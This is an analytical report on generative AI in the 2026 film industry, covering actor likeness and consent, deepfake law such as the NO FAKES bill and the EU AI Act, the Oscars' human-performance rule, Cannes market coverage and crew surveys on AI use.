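SAG-AFTRA condemned the "unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the big studios' trade group, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. The passages that Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) quotes are about copies of characters from the studios' films. The studios had a legal claim that the actors lacked, because copyright can cover a film character but not Tom Cruise's face.

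Even the studios might not be able to enforce their rights. According to The Decoder, the copyright lawyer Andres Guadamuz pointed out that ByteDance no longer had a known American presence. ByteDance could ignore a lawsuit, and a judgment would be worthless unless a country where the company holds assets enforced it.

ByteDance still made a deal with the MPA, and on 17 August the two announced protections for intellectual property (Knapp, 2026, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*). The protections cover Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream (Business Standard, 2026, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group*). ByteDance had a commercial reason to reach an agreement, because it wanted the studios as customers for Seedance.

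The change seems to have helped the actors too. The Russian games site PlayGround.ru reported on a study in which the newer Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property. The article's headline, *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, mentions deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt. But a filter that recognises two of the most famous faces in the world might not recognise someone who has had six small parts on television, and a user whose request Seedance blocks can try a different generator.

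### Finding copies and labelling them

Other companies, such as YouTube, try to find unauthorised videos after people post them. To use YouTube's likeness detection, an actor proves their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. The software then looks for the face in new uploads, and the actor reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them.

Searching for fakes and requesting their removal can limit the damage but not prevent it. YouTube can search only its own site, and the Cruise and Pitt clip spread on X. Search companies cover more sites, but they still need each site to cooperate, and the actor or their agent has to keep sending requests as people post new copies. SAG-AFTRA wrote in its FAQ that it had spoken to several companies offering to track replicas, and that until recently many had not shown it a viable business model.

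Provenance marks are meant to show where a file came from. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe and Google support, attaches a signed record of how a picture or video was made and edited. If someone tampers with the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. Google's SynthID instead hides a watermark in the image itself that software can detect but viewers can't see.

A signed record is easy to lose, because a person can film the screen or post the video on a site that strips the record out. A hidden watermark is harder to remove, but it exists only if the generator's developer added it. Neither shows whether the actor agreed. A perfect label on Robinson's video would have told viewers that it came from Seedance, but Cruise would still have been in it without permission.

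### State laws and the NO FAKES bill

When strangers copy their likeness, American actors have to rely largely on state laws, which vary. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices as well as their images, and allows claims against companies that distribute software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised replicas. ByteDance could therefore defend Seedance by arguing that most people use it for other purposes.

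Some state laws deal with narrower problems. In California, a company can't enforce a vague contract clause that lets it use a replica instead of hiring the actor if neither a lawyer nor a union represented the actor. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but it doesn't require them to hire real actors instead.

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone, famous or not, a national right to control the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. They could hold people and companies liable for making or distributing a replica without permission. Platforms would be liable if they knowingly hosted one, according to S&P Global (2026). If the bill had been law, Cruise could have used it against both Robinson and any platform that knowingly kept the clip up.

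Senators introduced the current version on 20 May, the last day of the Cannes market, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it through a procedure that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he wanted more protection for free speech, including satire like The Onion's. Chris Coons, another sponsor, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote, but the House would also have to pass the bill, and the House Judiciary Committee had not considered it by June.

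The technology trade group NetChoice and the American Civil Liberties Union share Cruz's worry, and warned of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who complains can get lawful material taken down. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* puts the maximum penalty at $750,000. A platform facing that penalty for one video would probably delete a legitimate parody of Cruise as quickly as a fake advertisement, because it gains very little by keeping either. Actors would get fast removals for the same reason. The objection is serious, but it supports clearer exceptions and penalties for false complaints more than it supports leaving actors to fifty different sets of state law.

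### Europe's labels and likeness rights

When Thierry Frémaux called at Cannes for legislation, the EU had already adopted some. Its AI Act requires companies that run generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. People who publish deepfakes professionally must also disclose that the content is artificial. When the EU adopted the law in 2024, it set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Makers of clearly artistic works, such as films, still have to disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

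These rules require telling the audience about a replica but don't require the actor's consent. To insist on consent, actors have to use data-protection law or national rights such as France's, which let people object to the use of their image. The French actors who complained in February about cloned voices already had such rights. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people a specific right against realistic digital imitations. A new right might help the French actors less than a cheaper way to enforce the old ones, since a performer who earns a few hundred euros from a job can't easily sue over it.

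### Consent as a condition of getting the job

Even a perfect register would record consent from an actor who agreed only because they needed the work. SAG-AFTRA's FAQ asks whether a producer can refuse to hire somebody who won't agree to a replica, and the union answers that "the short answer is yes."

The union argues in its defence that producers had always been able to do this and were just less open about it. Under the 2023 rules, a producer must ask for a scan at least 48 hours ahead, or at the time of hiring if that is later. The actor must sign a separate consent that describes the intended use in reasonably specific terms. These rules protect actors from signing a clause they haven't noticed, but not from accepting one they understand because they need the work.

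The 2026 contract adds that a producer must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. But the producer doesn't automatically have to disclose that reason, so an actor may have to decide whether to be scanned without knowing it.

Actors usually receive A.R.T.'s consent request later, when they have finished shooting and can't lose the part. That makes refusing easier, although they may still worry about getting the next job. Flawless said at Cannes that leading actors had begun to back its approach publicly, but they are the actors who can most easily click "Decline". Crabtree-Ireland's endorsement carries more weight because he represents other actors too.

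Voche feared that performers in financial difficulty would sell scans of themselves to studios, and thought extras were the most exposed. The €250 offer in the French actors' letter is the sort of deal he had in mind. A minimum price might fix this, but asking for consent more often wouldn't. Under the new film and television contract, a producer who uses a replica that the actor already owns must pay at least the rate for a day's acting, plus residuals (further payments when a film is shown again). The commercials contract goes further and requires advertisers to pay one and a half times the usual session fee when they generate a performance with a replica, so they save nothing on the actor's fee by using the replica instead of the actor.

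The NO FAKES bill would also limit replica licences to ten years, so an actor who signed a bad deal at 22 would at least be free of it at 32.

### Val Kilmer and consent by heirs

Val Kilmer died in 2025, but an April 2026 teaser for *As Deep as the Grave* showed him as a Catholic priest in the American Southwest of the 1920s. According to Asia IP, the filmmakers reportedly used archive footage and generative AI to create his performance at several ages, with the consent of his estate and his daughter Mercedes.

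Using an AI replica of Kilmer to play a priest after his death was acceptable by the standard Peter Jackson set out at Cannes, because the people responsible for Kilmer's legacy had agreed. After throat cancer damaged his voice, Kilmer worked with the company Sonantic on an AI version of it, which they made public in 2021. That suggests he wasn't against AI replicas in principle, but wanting his voice back doesn't necessarily mean he agreed to a role after his death. Heirs may have to guess what an actor would have wanted, and they stand to earn money if they consent.

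If a producer can't find an actor's heirs or other representative, SAG-AFTRA can consent in their place. The union said it would first make sure the producer had really looked, and that it expected to set up a way for members to leave instructions. A consent register would be well suited to recording those instructions. Actors could state while alive which kinds of roles they would accept and whether anyone may use their face at all, leaving their heirs less to guess.

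Voche would object even if Kilmer had left such instructions. He thinks new actors should replace those who die, especially when the same few stars already lead most of the biggest films. On that view, the living actors who might have played the priest lose out, and nobody needs their consent.

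## Whether assistive AI can be separated from generative AI

Scott Mann told actors to fear only some kinds of AI. "Assistive AI is safe and everyone is using it," he told TheWrap at Cannes. He compared AI to the Force in *Star Wars*, which has a good side and a dark side. A producer who accepts this distinction can buy tools like his and still object to Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress.

### Four tests

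In the best case for assistive AI, an actor performs a scene on camera and an editor later uses software to change one word, which saves the production a reshoot and takes nothing from the actor. Most of what the audience sees is still the actor's performance. The actor has watched and approved the new version, and the developers trained the software to draw mouths using footage they had permission to use.

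That story makes four separate claims, and a use of AI can pass some of these tests and fail others:

- Performance: a person acted, spoke or sang before anyone used the software.
- Alteration: the software changes that performance instead of producing a new one.
- Consent: the performer agreed to the change.
- Data: the developers had permission to train on the material they used.

A company that clones voices always passes the performance test, because it starts from a recording of somebody. If Ruairí Robinson's clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt began as footage of two stuntmen, it passes both the performance and alteration tests, though neither star consented. A model trained entirely on licensed pictures can still generate an actress who doesn't exist.

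Flawless uses another test: whether a human would still have done the job without the tool. TheWrap drew the line by technology and wrote that large language models drive generative AI, but its example, Sora, was a video model. A scheduling assistant that reads a script and works out which actors are needed each day is more likely to use a language model, and people at Cannes weren't afraid of that kind of tool.

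### The tests applied

| Use of AI | Performance came first? | Alters it? | Performer agreed? | Permission for training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual dubbing | Yes | Mostly, but the mouth is new | Depends on the production | Flawless says so |
| Hungarian in *The Brutalist* | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to the editor | Unclear |
| Singing in *Emilia Pérez* | Yes, by two people | Partly, since it blends them | Probably | Unclear |
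| AI-made sets in *Bitcoin* | Yes | No, it generates what surrounds the actors | Not needed for the sets | Unclear |
| Storyboards | No | No | No performer to ask | Depends on the model |
| Scheduling | No | No | No performer to ask | Depends on the model |

Visual dubbing generates new pixels, but they show a real person's mouth, and the actor's eyes and gestures don't change. If the actor records the new words, as the Swedish cast of *Watch the Skies* did, the voice is theirs too. If the mouth movements are based on a dubbing actor's face instead, the face on screen combines two people's performances.

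*The Brutalist* comes closest to a purely assistive case. Its director, Brady Corbet, said his sound team had worked with the Ukrainian company Respeecher to "refine certain vowels" in Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue, Deadline (2025) reported. The team did not change the English dialogue. Dávid Jancsó, the film's editor and a native Hungarian speaker, said that both actors had agreed to the work and that he had also fed his own voice into the software. So a few of the sounds came partly from him. The change was small, but an accent is part of an actor's performance, and Brody won an Oscar for the role.

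Respeecher also worked on Jacques Audiard's musical *Emilia Pérez*, which won the Jury Prize at Cannes in 2024. The sound team reportedly used voice cloning to extend Karla Sofía Gascón's singing range, blending her voice with that of Camille, a singer who co-wrote the songs. Both women sang, and whether the blended voice is an altered performance or a new one depends on how much of each singer is left. Calling the technology "assistive" doesn't help to decide that. Respeecher was happy to discuss such work, and its chief executive, Alex Serdiuk, was due to speak at the 2025 Cannes market on a panel that would cover both films.

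The sets in *Bitcoin* easily pass the performance test because real actors performed in the grey room. But the test protects actors, who can't consent on behalf of the people with the most to lose from a generated set: those who would have built it and those whose photographs were used to train the model. The producers won't name the program, so nobody outside the production can check what it was trained on.

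Alan Pao's company NewHollywood.com, which TheWrap calls an assistive AI company, works with studios such as Disney on storyboards (drawings that plan a film's shots), accounting and scheduling. A tool that draws storyboards from a description is generative by almost any definition, although the audience never sees the result. No actors appear in storyboards, but somebody is usually paid to draw them. Martin Scorsese caused an outcry when he announced that he wanted to use AI for his storyboards, according to franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle dans le cinéma* (2026).

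Using AI for scheduling raises the fewest objections. It fails the performance test only because scheduling involves no performance, which suggests that Mann's best case applies to dubbing and line changes rather than to assistive AI in general.

### Copyright and creative work

An AI tool's copyright risk depends on its training data. The label "assistive" doesn't describe that data, so a producer has to ask about it separately. TheWrap wrote that assistive tools "don't particularly threaten copyright or creative output". The copyright claim is true of a tool that learns an actor's mouth movements from the production's own footage and recreates them in the same film. But a storyboard generator can also be called assistive, and one trained on other people's drawings raises the same legal questions as a video generator trained on other people's films.

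The claim about creative work is weaker. TheWrap's first example of a harmless tool is foreign-language dubbing, which is also the job of thousands of actors. The effect on them depends on how a production uses the software. Amazon still needed English-speaking actors for *Maxton Hall*, but *Watch the Skies* needed no dubbing cast. A production could also clone the original actor's voice and generate the lines in the new language, so that nobody would record them. A vendor could sell all three approaches as assistive dubbing.

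Better lip-sync might persuade more people to watch dubbed films and so create work for dubbing actors, but only if producers keep hiring them to record the voices.

### What dubbing actors say

Dubbing actors and their unions have complained most about cloned voices. Pasave, a platform of most of Spain's dubbing and voice-over unions, is considering legal action against websites it accuses of cloning members' voices and offering them in catalogues without permission or pay. This came after 25 actors won in France against two American platforms, according to del Amo (2026) in *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA*. In India, Duggal (2026) wrote in *AI Has a Voice. Artists Are Losing Theirs* that the threat of dubbing artists being cloned and replaced is "already real".

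These actors also complicate the consent test, because a dubbed role has two performers. For decades, Alain Dorval voiced Sylvester Stallone for French audiences. *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) recounts how Dorval's voice came back after his death. Even if Stallone approved every movement of his lips in the French version of a film, that would not settle who may use Dorval's voice. A system that requires consent only from the actor on screen would leave out the person whose job is most at risk.

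The Japan Actors Union, which has about 2,600 members, published the most detailed demands on 15 October. It wants companies to get separate consent for training a model on a performer's recordings, generating speech and using the result commercially. It also wants agreements limited to a year and performers paid for a synthesised voice as a new form of performance, according to Фильм Про's *Японский профсоюз актёров предложил новые правила использования ИИ*. Consent under Flawless' A.R.T. is much narrower, since an actor approves or declines a finished shot. The union's proposed rules don't depend on whether a tool is assistive, because a voice actor whose recordings train a model needs the same protection whatever the vendor calls it.

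Even separate consents mean less when the performer is a child, because a parent can sign for a seven-year-old who may feel differently about it at 18. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter condemning AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts.

### The Academy's rule for the Oscars

Eleven days before the Cannes market opened, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, published its rules for films released in 2026. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be "human-authored". It also allows the Academy to ask film-makers for more information about their use of generative AI.

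Africanews' *The Oscars are drawing a new line on artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that the Academy did not ban AI. The Academy's position is that AI tools used elsewhere in a film, such as in visual effects, "neither help nor harm" the chances of a nomination. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) reported that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. The Academy compared AI to earlier technologies such as sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, much as Peter Jackson did at Cannes.

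The Academy's AI rules depend on the kind of award, not the kind of software. The actors in *Bitcoin* could compete for acting awards even though AI generated their sets. The acting rule combines the performance and consent tests, but the announcement sets no condition on training data, so a film could use sets from a model trained on unlicensed pictures and remain eligible.

The rule clearly excludes Tilly Norwood, whose Instagram account posted "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" in March, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). It is less clear how the rule applies to real actors whose performances have been altered. Dominic Lees, a film academic, has criticised the rule as unclear, and the cases above support his criticism. The rule requires performance by "humans", but doesn't specify that one human must supply all of it, so Gascón's singing might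 pass even though part of the voice was Camille's. It is also unclear whether an actor must consent only to playing the role or also to each later change. The rule would be hard to apply to an actor who agreed to the film but declined a new line in A.R.T., and whose producer overrode the refusal.

A stricter rule, such as a limit on the share of frames that software may alter, would require the Academy to decide whether to count digital make-up and the removal of stunt wires, which film-makers have used for years. The right to ask questions lets the Academy look at each film individually, but producers won't know beforehand how much alteration is too much.

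### Whether Cannes banned AI films

Reports about the festival's rule on AI contradict each other. The AP report in Newsday said that, "for now", Cannes was not banning AI from its selections. The Guardian reported that the festival had barred films made mainly with AI from the competition, and Film Stories referred to "new Cannes rules" that kept out film-makers who use certain kinds of AI.

The festival's published regulations support AP. The Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations Official Selection feature films* (2025) don't mention AI. They require a film to be recent and not to have screened on the internet or at another international festival, and a competition film must also get a cinema release in France. The closest clause is a guarantee that the makers respected the "integrity and dignity" of everyone who contributed. An actor might invoke it over an unwanted alteration, but it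 doesn't exclude any technology. Entrants must also meet separate preselection conditions, where the festival could also put a restriction.

*Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films* (2026), a blog post by someone who sells an AI film-planning tool, dates the supposed ban to 9 April. It claims that the festival made films ineligible for the Palme d'Or if generative AI drove the script, the images or the main performances. The post cites no festival document, and the regulations contain no such rule. The timing is also odd, because producers had to submit their features by 13 March, almost four weeks before the supposed change to the entry requirements. The post also quotes the festival's president, Iris Knobloch, as saying that AI "will never know how to feel". If she did say that, a reporter could have mistaken her opinion for a rule.

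Using generative AI did not disqualify Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary from the official selection. It played as a special screening, which the regulations count as part of that selection. Thierry Frémaux later praised it as one of the "experiments" there, in the Festival de Cannes' *Thierry Frémaux reflects on the 79th edition in an interview with Variety* (2026). TheWrap was therefore wrong to write that AI wasn't visible in any film at the festival. But special screenings don't compete for the Palme d'Or, so the documentary doesn't show how the festival would have treated an AI film entered for the competition.

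The festival's later documents don't contain a ban either. *Regulations 2027 La Cinef* (2026), its rules for student films, has no AI clause, and *Submission for films for the 2027 Official Selection is now open!*, its November call for entries, doesn't mention AI. Cannes probably had no published ban in 2026. It could still keep AI films out, because the regulations give it "sole discretion" over what it selects. Frémaux can turn down *Hell Grind* without giving a reason, as he does with thousands of other films.

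### Labels and subsidies

Frémaux suggested that films might one day carry a notice that they had been "made without artificial intelligence", like the labels on organic food and wine (RTÉ, 2026). Such a label would avoid the argument over what is assistive, because any use of AI would rule a film out, even if it was only used for the shooting schedule. If Frémaux allowed an exception for scheduling, he would have to decide whether to allow other uses too, such as adjusting an actor's vowels.

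Some viewers already take the strict view. At the Annecy animation festival on 22 June, spectators disrupted the premiere of Hisko Hulsing's short film *Danse Macabre* because it was made using AI. Le Film français' *Annecy 2026* (2026) reported that the film-makers had used one very specific tool, which accounted for 5% of the production process. That small share evidently did not matter to the protesters, so producers may not be able to calm an audience by calling a tool "assistive".

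France's film agency, the CNC, has more leverage over producers than audiences do because it hands out subsidies. On 14 October it adopted rules on the use of AI in films that apply for its funding, and it has since added them to its general aid regulations, according to Satellifacts' *CNC : le RGA intègre les règles d'octroi des aides* (2026). French producers seeking CNC aid now have to check those rules before using AI to close a budget gap.

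## Whether dealmakers warmed to AI, and how they differed from the stars

TheWrap's headline from Cannes included the phrase "Curiosity Wins Over Fear", but in the article TheWrap wrote more carefully that AI had turned a corner among "some film professionals". A juror's acceptance of AI changes little, whereas acceptance by distributors and sales agents matters because they help decide which films get made. If they had stopped fearing AI, producers could use it without worrying that nobody would buy the result.

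### Who the reporters quoted

TheWrap gave the views of nine named people, none of whom was a distributor or a sales agent. Five had a business interest in AI. Scott Mann sells Flawless's tools, Alan Pao runs NewHollywood.com, and Jon Erwin and Darren Aronofsky both run studios that make films with AI. Todd Terrazas co-founded AI on the Lot, an annual conference where film-makers learn about the technology. The other four were stars and directors. Demi Moore and Peter Jackson were relaxed about AI, but Guillermo del Toro and Seth Rogen were not.

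TheWrap's article came closest to covering dealmakers when it mentioned buyers going to hear about *Bitcoin* at the Majestic hotel, but it did not report what any of them thought. Their attendance is weak evidence that they had warmed to AI, because listening to pitches is a buyer's job.

Terrazas said his AI conference had grown from 600 people to 1,200, and he expected 2,000 in June. That growth shows real interest, but people who sign up for an AI conference don't represent the film business as a whole. Erwin was surprised that other producers weren't already using methods he had worked out years earlier. Although he and Mann were partly talking about different tools, his surprise doesn't fit well with Mann's claim, in the same article, that "everyone is using" assistive AI.

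The AP report in Newsday has a similar weakness. AP wrote that "in many quarters, the tone is softening", and the first person it quoted in support was Mann, who said outside a party thrown by Flawless that Cannes was "definitely a turning point". The only film buyer AP quoted, Kent Sanderson of Bleecker Street, said AI was "going to be a part of our business", which doesn't necessarily mean he welcomed it.

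Mann may still be right. Flawless has been making its case since 2019, so he would notice if producers had become more receptive. But a vendor also wants producers to believe that everyone else has accepted AI, because refusing it then looks risky. His claim would be more convincing if a few distributors had told the reporters the same thing.

### Film traders left as the AI people arrived

Screen Daily reported that many buyers and sellers were in Cannes days before the market opened on 12 May, and that some left as early as Saturday 16 May. One had notably more meetings on the Monday before the opening than on the Monday after. People who work in AI and virtual production (filming actors together with digital sets) took their place, and the seafront was "heaving" with them in the second week. The market had scheduled more than 20 technology sessions for its last four days.

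TheWrap's article covers a yacht party on Friday and a summit on Saturday, and AP's mentions a film that stood out over the weekend. Both therefore came out just as the film traders were leaving.

Dealmakers can seem to have warmed to AI when only the mix of people at the market has changed. Suppose 20 of the 100 film traders in town like AI. If 60 traders leave, in the same proportions, and 60 AI vendors who all like it arrive, a reporter who interviews people at random will find about 68% in favour, up from 20%.

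In *Deal Scene*, Ravindran described this split for The Ankler on the Monday. She found the festival and market muted and deals slow. Richard Lorber, the head of the distributor Kino Lorber, told her about an "other Cannes", where talk of AI and online creators had brought in new people. His comment was about these newcomers rather than old colleagues warming to AI.

Follows gives better evidence that some minds changed, because he spent the week talking to buyers, sellers and financiers and compared what he heard with the year before. In 2025, he recalled, AI seemed to be everywhere but nobody knew what to do with it. In 2026 people were comfortable saying they used it to simulate focus groups, see which films shared an audience, draw storyboards and suggest marketing copy. He described AI in this role as "an analyst, not an author", while AI as a creator remained "unsayable in polite company".

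A sales agent risks little by asking a model which audiences might like a thriller, because the public never sees the answer and the agent can ignore a bad one. The same agent may still think that nobody would pay to see *Hell Grind*. So Follows supports TheWrap's account if the curiosity was about office software, but not if it was about AI-generated films.

He also tried to count the start-ups that pitched him tools for storyboards and other preparation, but he forgot to write them down and could say only that there were more than twelve. His estimate shows just that many people were selling AI, which nobody disputes.

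### What dealmakers did with their money

Some dealmakers travelled a long way to meet AI film-makers, though not at Cannes. Zack London, who works as Gossip Goblin, makes short satirical AI films from a Stockholm flat with a team of eight, and the films have had more than 500 million views. Follows cites a Hollywood Reporter story that agents, producers and studios from Los Angeles were flying to Sweden to see him. Flying to Stockholm is stronger evidence of interest than visiting a nearby hotel suite during the market. But agents would probably court anyone with an audience that large, whatever tools they used.

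At Cannes, the established sales company 193 took on two films that used generative AI, Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary and *Bitcoin*. However, sales agents usually earn a commission, and the distributor commits the money. Six months later, it was still unclear when audiences would be able to see the documentary, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* (2026).

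Buyers also have a reason to keep quiet about any enthusiasm. Ravindran noted that they often wait until after the market for prices to fall. A distributor who praised an AI film to a reporter would help the seller.

### How often AI appeared in the programme

In *What does the Marché du Film 2026 programme say*, Follows (2026) counted how many of the 742 events in three years of the market's conference schedules mentioned AI.

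| Year | Events mentioning AI | All conference events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 260 | 10.4% |
| 2025 | 21 | 239 | 8.8% |
| 2026 | 31 | 243 | 12.8% |

AI's share rose by almost half between 2025 and 2026, but the 2026 total is only four events higher than in 2024. Follows thought the dip in 2025 looked like fatigue after the excitement over ChatGPT, but the numbers are so small that a few sessions more or fewer would change the trend. The 2026 programme gave as much room to co-production as to AI. It had 32 sessions on co-production, an older way of coping with a shortage of money, in which producers from several countries split a film's cost.

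The count doesn't measure what the audience thought, because organisers and sponsors decide what goes into a programme. Follows suspects that panels have multiplied partly because a sponsor will pay to put its chief executive on one.

The session titles changed more than the number of sessions. In 2024, speakers were still discussing what AI might mean for film-makers. In 2026, one session was called "How AI Agents Give Top Sales Teams an Unfair Advantage" (an AI agent is a program that carries out a series of tasks on its own). This fits what Follows later heard in conversation, that the film trade had found uses for AI in its own offices.

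Follows also tracked how often Screen Daily, The Hollywood Reporter and Variety mentioned new technologies in their Cannes coverage from 2019 to 2026. He concluded that AI was a bigger and more lasting subject than earlier fashions such as virtual reality and NFTs, the digital ownership certificates people traded in 2021. This is good evidence that AI isn't a fad at Cannes, but it doesn't measure approval, because a story about the French actors' letter raises the count as much as one about a satisfied customer.

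### Guillaume Esmiol's summit

Guillaume Esmiol, who runs the market, previously worked in business development and innovation at a French television network. He told Roxborough that if people have fears about AI, the market's job is to explain the technology and address those fears. He wanted "real, concrete use cases" from actual films, as well as debates about intellectual property.

He was less neutral about how to frame the subject. "We don't want to speak about AI replacing creativity," he said. He preferred to talk about AI that enhances creativity and creates business, which he said was why he held an "AI for Talent Summit" instead of just an AI summit. Actors who fear being replaced might have liked a session about that.

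The AI for Talent Summit was held at a beach venue on the mornings of 15 and 16 May. Marché du Film's *Cannes Next’s AI for Talent Summit Returns for a Second Edition* (2026) describes it as invitation-only and aimed at top executives, investors, senior technology professionals and the media, so people outside those groups would have found it hard to get in. Marché du Film's *AI for Talent Summit* (2026) recommends it to people looking for investment opportunities. Most of the talent there was on stage, including the directors Aronofsky and Xavier Gens, whom Esmiol had booked.

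Esmiol has a commercial reason to welcome AI companies, because film traders are staying for less time and technology companies also pay for passes and stands. His argument for explaining AI may still be sound, but his programme is weak evidence that film buyers asked for it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI took part. On 11 May, Esmiol named OpenAI and Nvidia among the technology companies whose leaders would join the discussions. Follows had studied the schedule about ten days before he travelled and found no speaker from OpenAI or Anthropic. He wrote that the companies behind the most advanced AI were "not there".

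They can both be right if Follows's data left out the summit's speakers, which seems likely. He described the summit as being about AI in casting agencies, so he apparently knew little more than its title. He also overlooked Google, whose senior vice-president James Manyika was due to appear there with Aronofsky. OpenAI was probably on the summit's bill but not in the open programme. It is unclear whether anybody from the company turned up, because Esmiol was speaking before the event and line-ups change. Deadline reported that the 2025 summit lost a keynote speaker, the Lucasfilm effects executive Rob Bredow, about a week beforehand.

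### Google at the market, Meta at the festival

Google, an early participant in Flawless's platform, was courting filmmakers, while Meta's deal was with the festival. Meta (2026) announced on 11 May that it had become an official partner for several years. It replaced TikTok, according to The News, and planned promotional events for its Ray-Ban glasses, which can record video. The festival had an ordinary reason to want Meta as a partner, since the Festival de Cannes (2026) credited it with helping the festival's posts reach new audiences abroad. Views of those posts rose 273% from the year before, but views of France Télévisions' Cannes coverage also quadrupled, so it is unclear how much of the growth was due to Meta.

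nss magazine reported that many people in the French film industry were angry about the choice of partner. It contrasted the choice with a 9 April speech by Iris Knobloch, the festival's president, who accepted that AI had already entered studios and editing rooms but said "we refuse to let it dictate its law to cinema". The supposed ban on AI films is also dated 9 April, so reports of a ban may have started with this speech.

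### What film crews told researchers

Mann's claim that everyone uses assistive AI is easier to check among crews than among dealmakers, because researchers have surveyed crews. Lees and Byrne (2026) surveyed British film and television workers for *AI skills in film and television production*, in research that ran from January to May 2026. Of the 131 who answered, 31% never used AI at work, 34% rarely did, and only 14% used it frequently or always.

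The users mostly gave chatbots routine tasks. One production manager used ChatGPT to alphabetize lists, and another used AI tools to help with risk assessments and emails. Art departments were among the heaviest users, while a property master saw no need for AI. Almost all respondents agreed that AI should stay out of creative work, and 71% were somewhat or very concerned about its effect on their own jobs.

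The sample is small and self-selected, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented. The results could also understate use a little, because Avid and Adobe have built AI into software that editors already have, and an editor may not think of searching a transcript as using AI. Even so, two-thirds of the sample reported using AI rarely or never, so regular use was far from universal in this group.

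Filmustage's online survey of 1,000 American film workers in July gives a very different impression. *The Show Must Go On Even When You Can't* reports that nearly half had passed off AI-generated work as their own, and that one in five did so regularly. The two surveys don't flatly contradict each other, since someone who rarely uses AI could have passed off its work once. But Filmustage sells AI scheduling and budgeting software, and it tells readers that the safest course is to adopt assistive tools like its own.

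Filmustage's own results don't support its conclusion that adopting AI is "what protects a paycheck". Four in ten respondents said they had already lost work or income to AI, and Filmustage found that these were largely the people who were using it. If anything, that overlap suggests that using AI had not protected them.

Executives seem keener on AI than crews are. *Media & Entertainment insights* (2026), a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, found that the industry's boards had committed to AI early and were approving large investments that staff weren't fully using. Fifty-four percent of respondents said front-line workers needed the most help adopting it.

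### David Fincher and hidden use

Mann's claim that many people won't admit to using AI is hard to test, because a film-maker's silence can't disprove it if silence counts as a sign of secret use. The best evidence for the claim came from David Fincher six months later.

Fincher directed *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* for Netflix, from a script by Quentin Tarantino, with Brad Pitt as an ageing stuntman. The AI work had probably begun before Cannes, since Bloomberg reported in March that InterPositive, the company Netflix had bought from Ben Affleck, had helped produce an upcoming film with Pitt. Viewers started looking for AI in *Cliff Booth* when the trailers came out, and several critics complained about it after seeing the whole film in November. *David Fincher Says He's No 'Luddite' When It Comes to AI* (Yee, 2026) quotes the film-maker Patrick Tomasso, who called the AI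 "blatant and egregious" and was shocked that more reviewers hadn't mentioned it.

At first Fincher defended the technology without explaining what he had done with it. "Well, it exists. Should we not use it?" he asked in a *Los Angeles Times* interview. On a podcast recorded before the complaints, he said that ideally he would still build sets and hire actors, but software would correct the focus and move stray hairs. Welch (2026) reports in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* that Fincher wanted the results to be "based on real human beings", who would have to repeat a scene only 15 times instead of the many more takes he is notorious for requesting.

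*Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* (Strange, 2026) reports that he then told the *Telegraph* he had used AI to insert dialogue and to make a wig move like real hair in the wind. The lead actors weren't available for a beach scene, so the crew filmed the beach without them, scanned their bodies, recorded how they walked and added them afterwards.

Fincher insisted that "the behavior is sacred" and that he had no controls for changing a performance. But The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* (2026) explains that he also likes the idea of using AI to match an actor's lips in one take to a better reading of the line from another. The audience would watch a performance that the actor never gave in one piece. This isn't entirely new, since editors have long laid the sound of one take over the picture of another. Flawless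 built its consent system for this sort of change.

The episode partly supports Mann. A famous director used AI extensively and gave the details only after people complained. But he had hardly kept it secret, since the credits list a "generative consultant". Netflix wasn't hiding its use of AI in general either. In October it announced that as many as 300 of its productions had used AI, according to The A.V. Club. Affleck, Danny Boyle and Ava DuVernay had all acknowledged using it in new films.

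Fincher's experience suggests why others keep quiet. Landymore (2026) wrote in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* that *Cliff Booth* had solid reviews before the argument about AI took over. Better software may not solve this. Strange didn't remember any AI moment that spoiled the illusion while he was watching, yet he still felt "unnecessarily experimented on" and would have preferred a body double on the beach. Most of what Fincher described would pass Flawless's test for assistive AI, which Mann had called safe, but it damaged Fincher's reputation even though it did his actors no obvious harm.

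### The American Film Market in November

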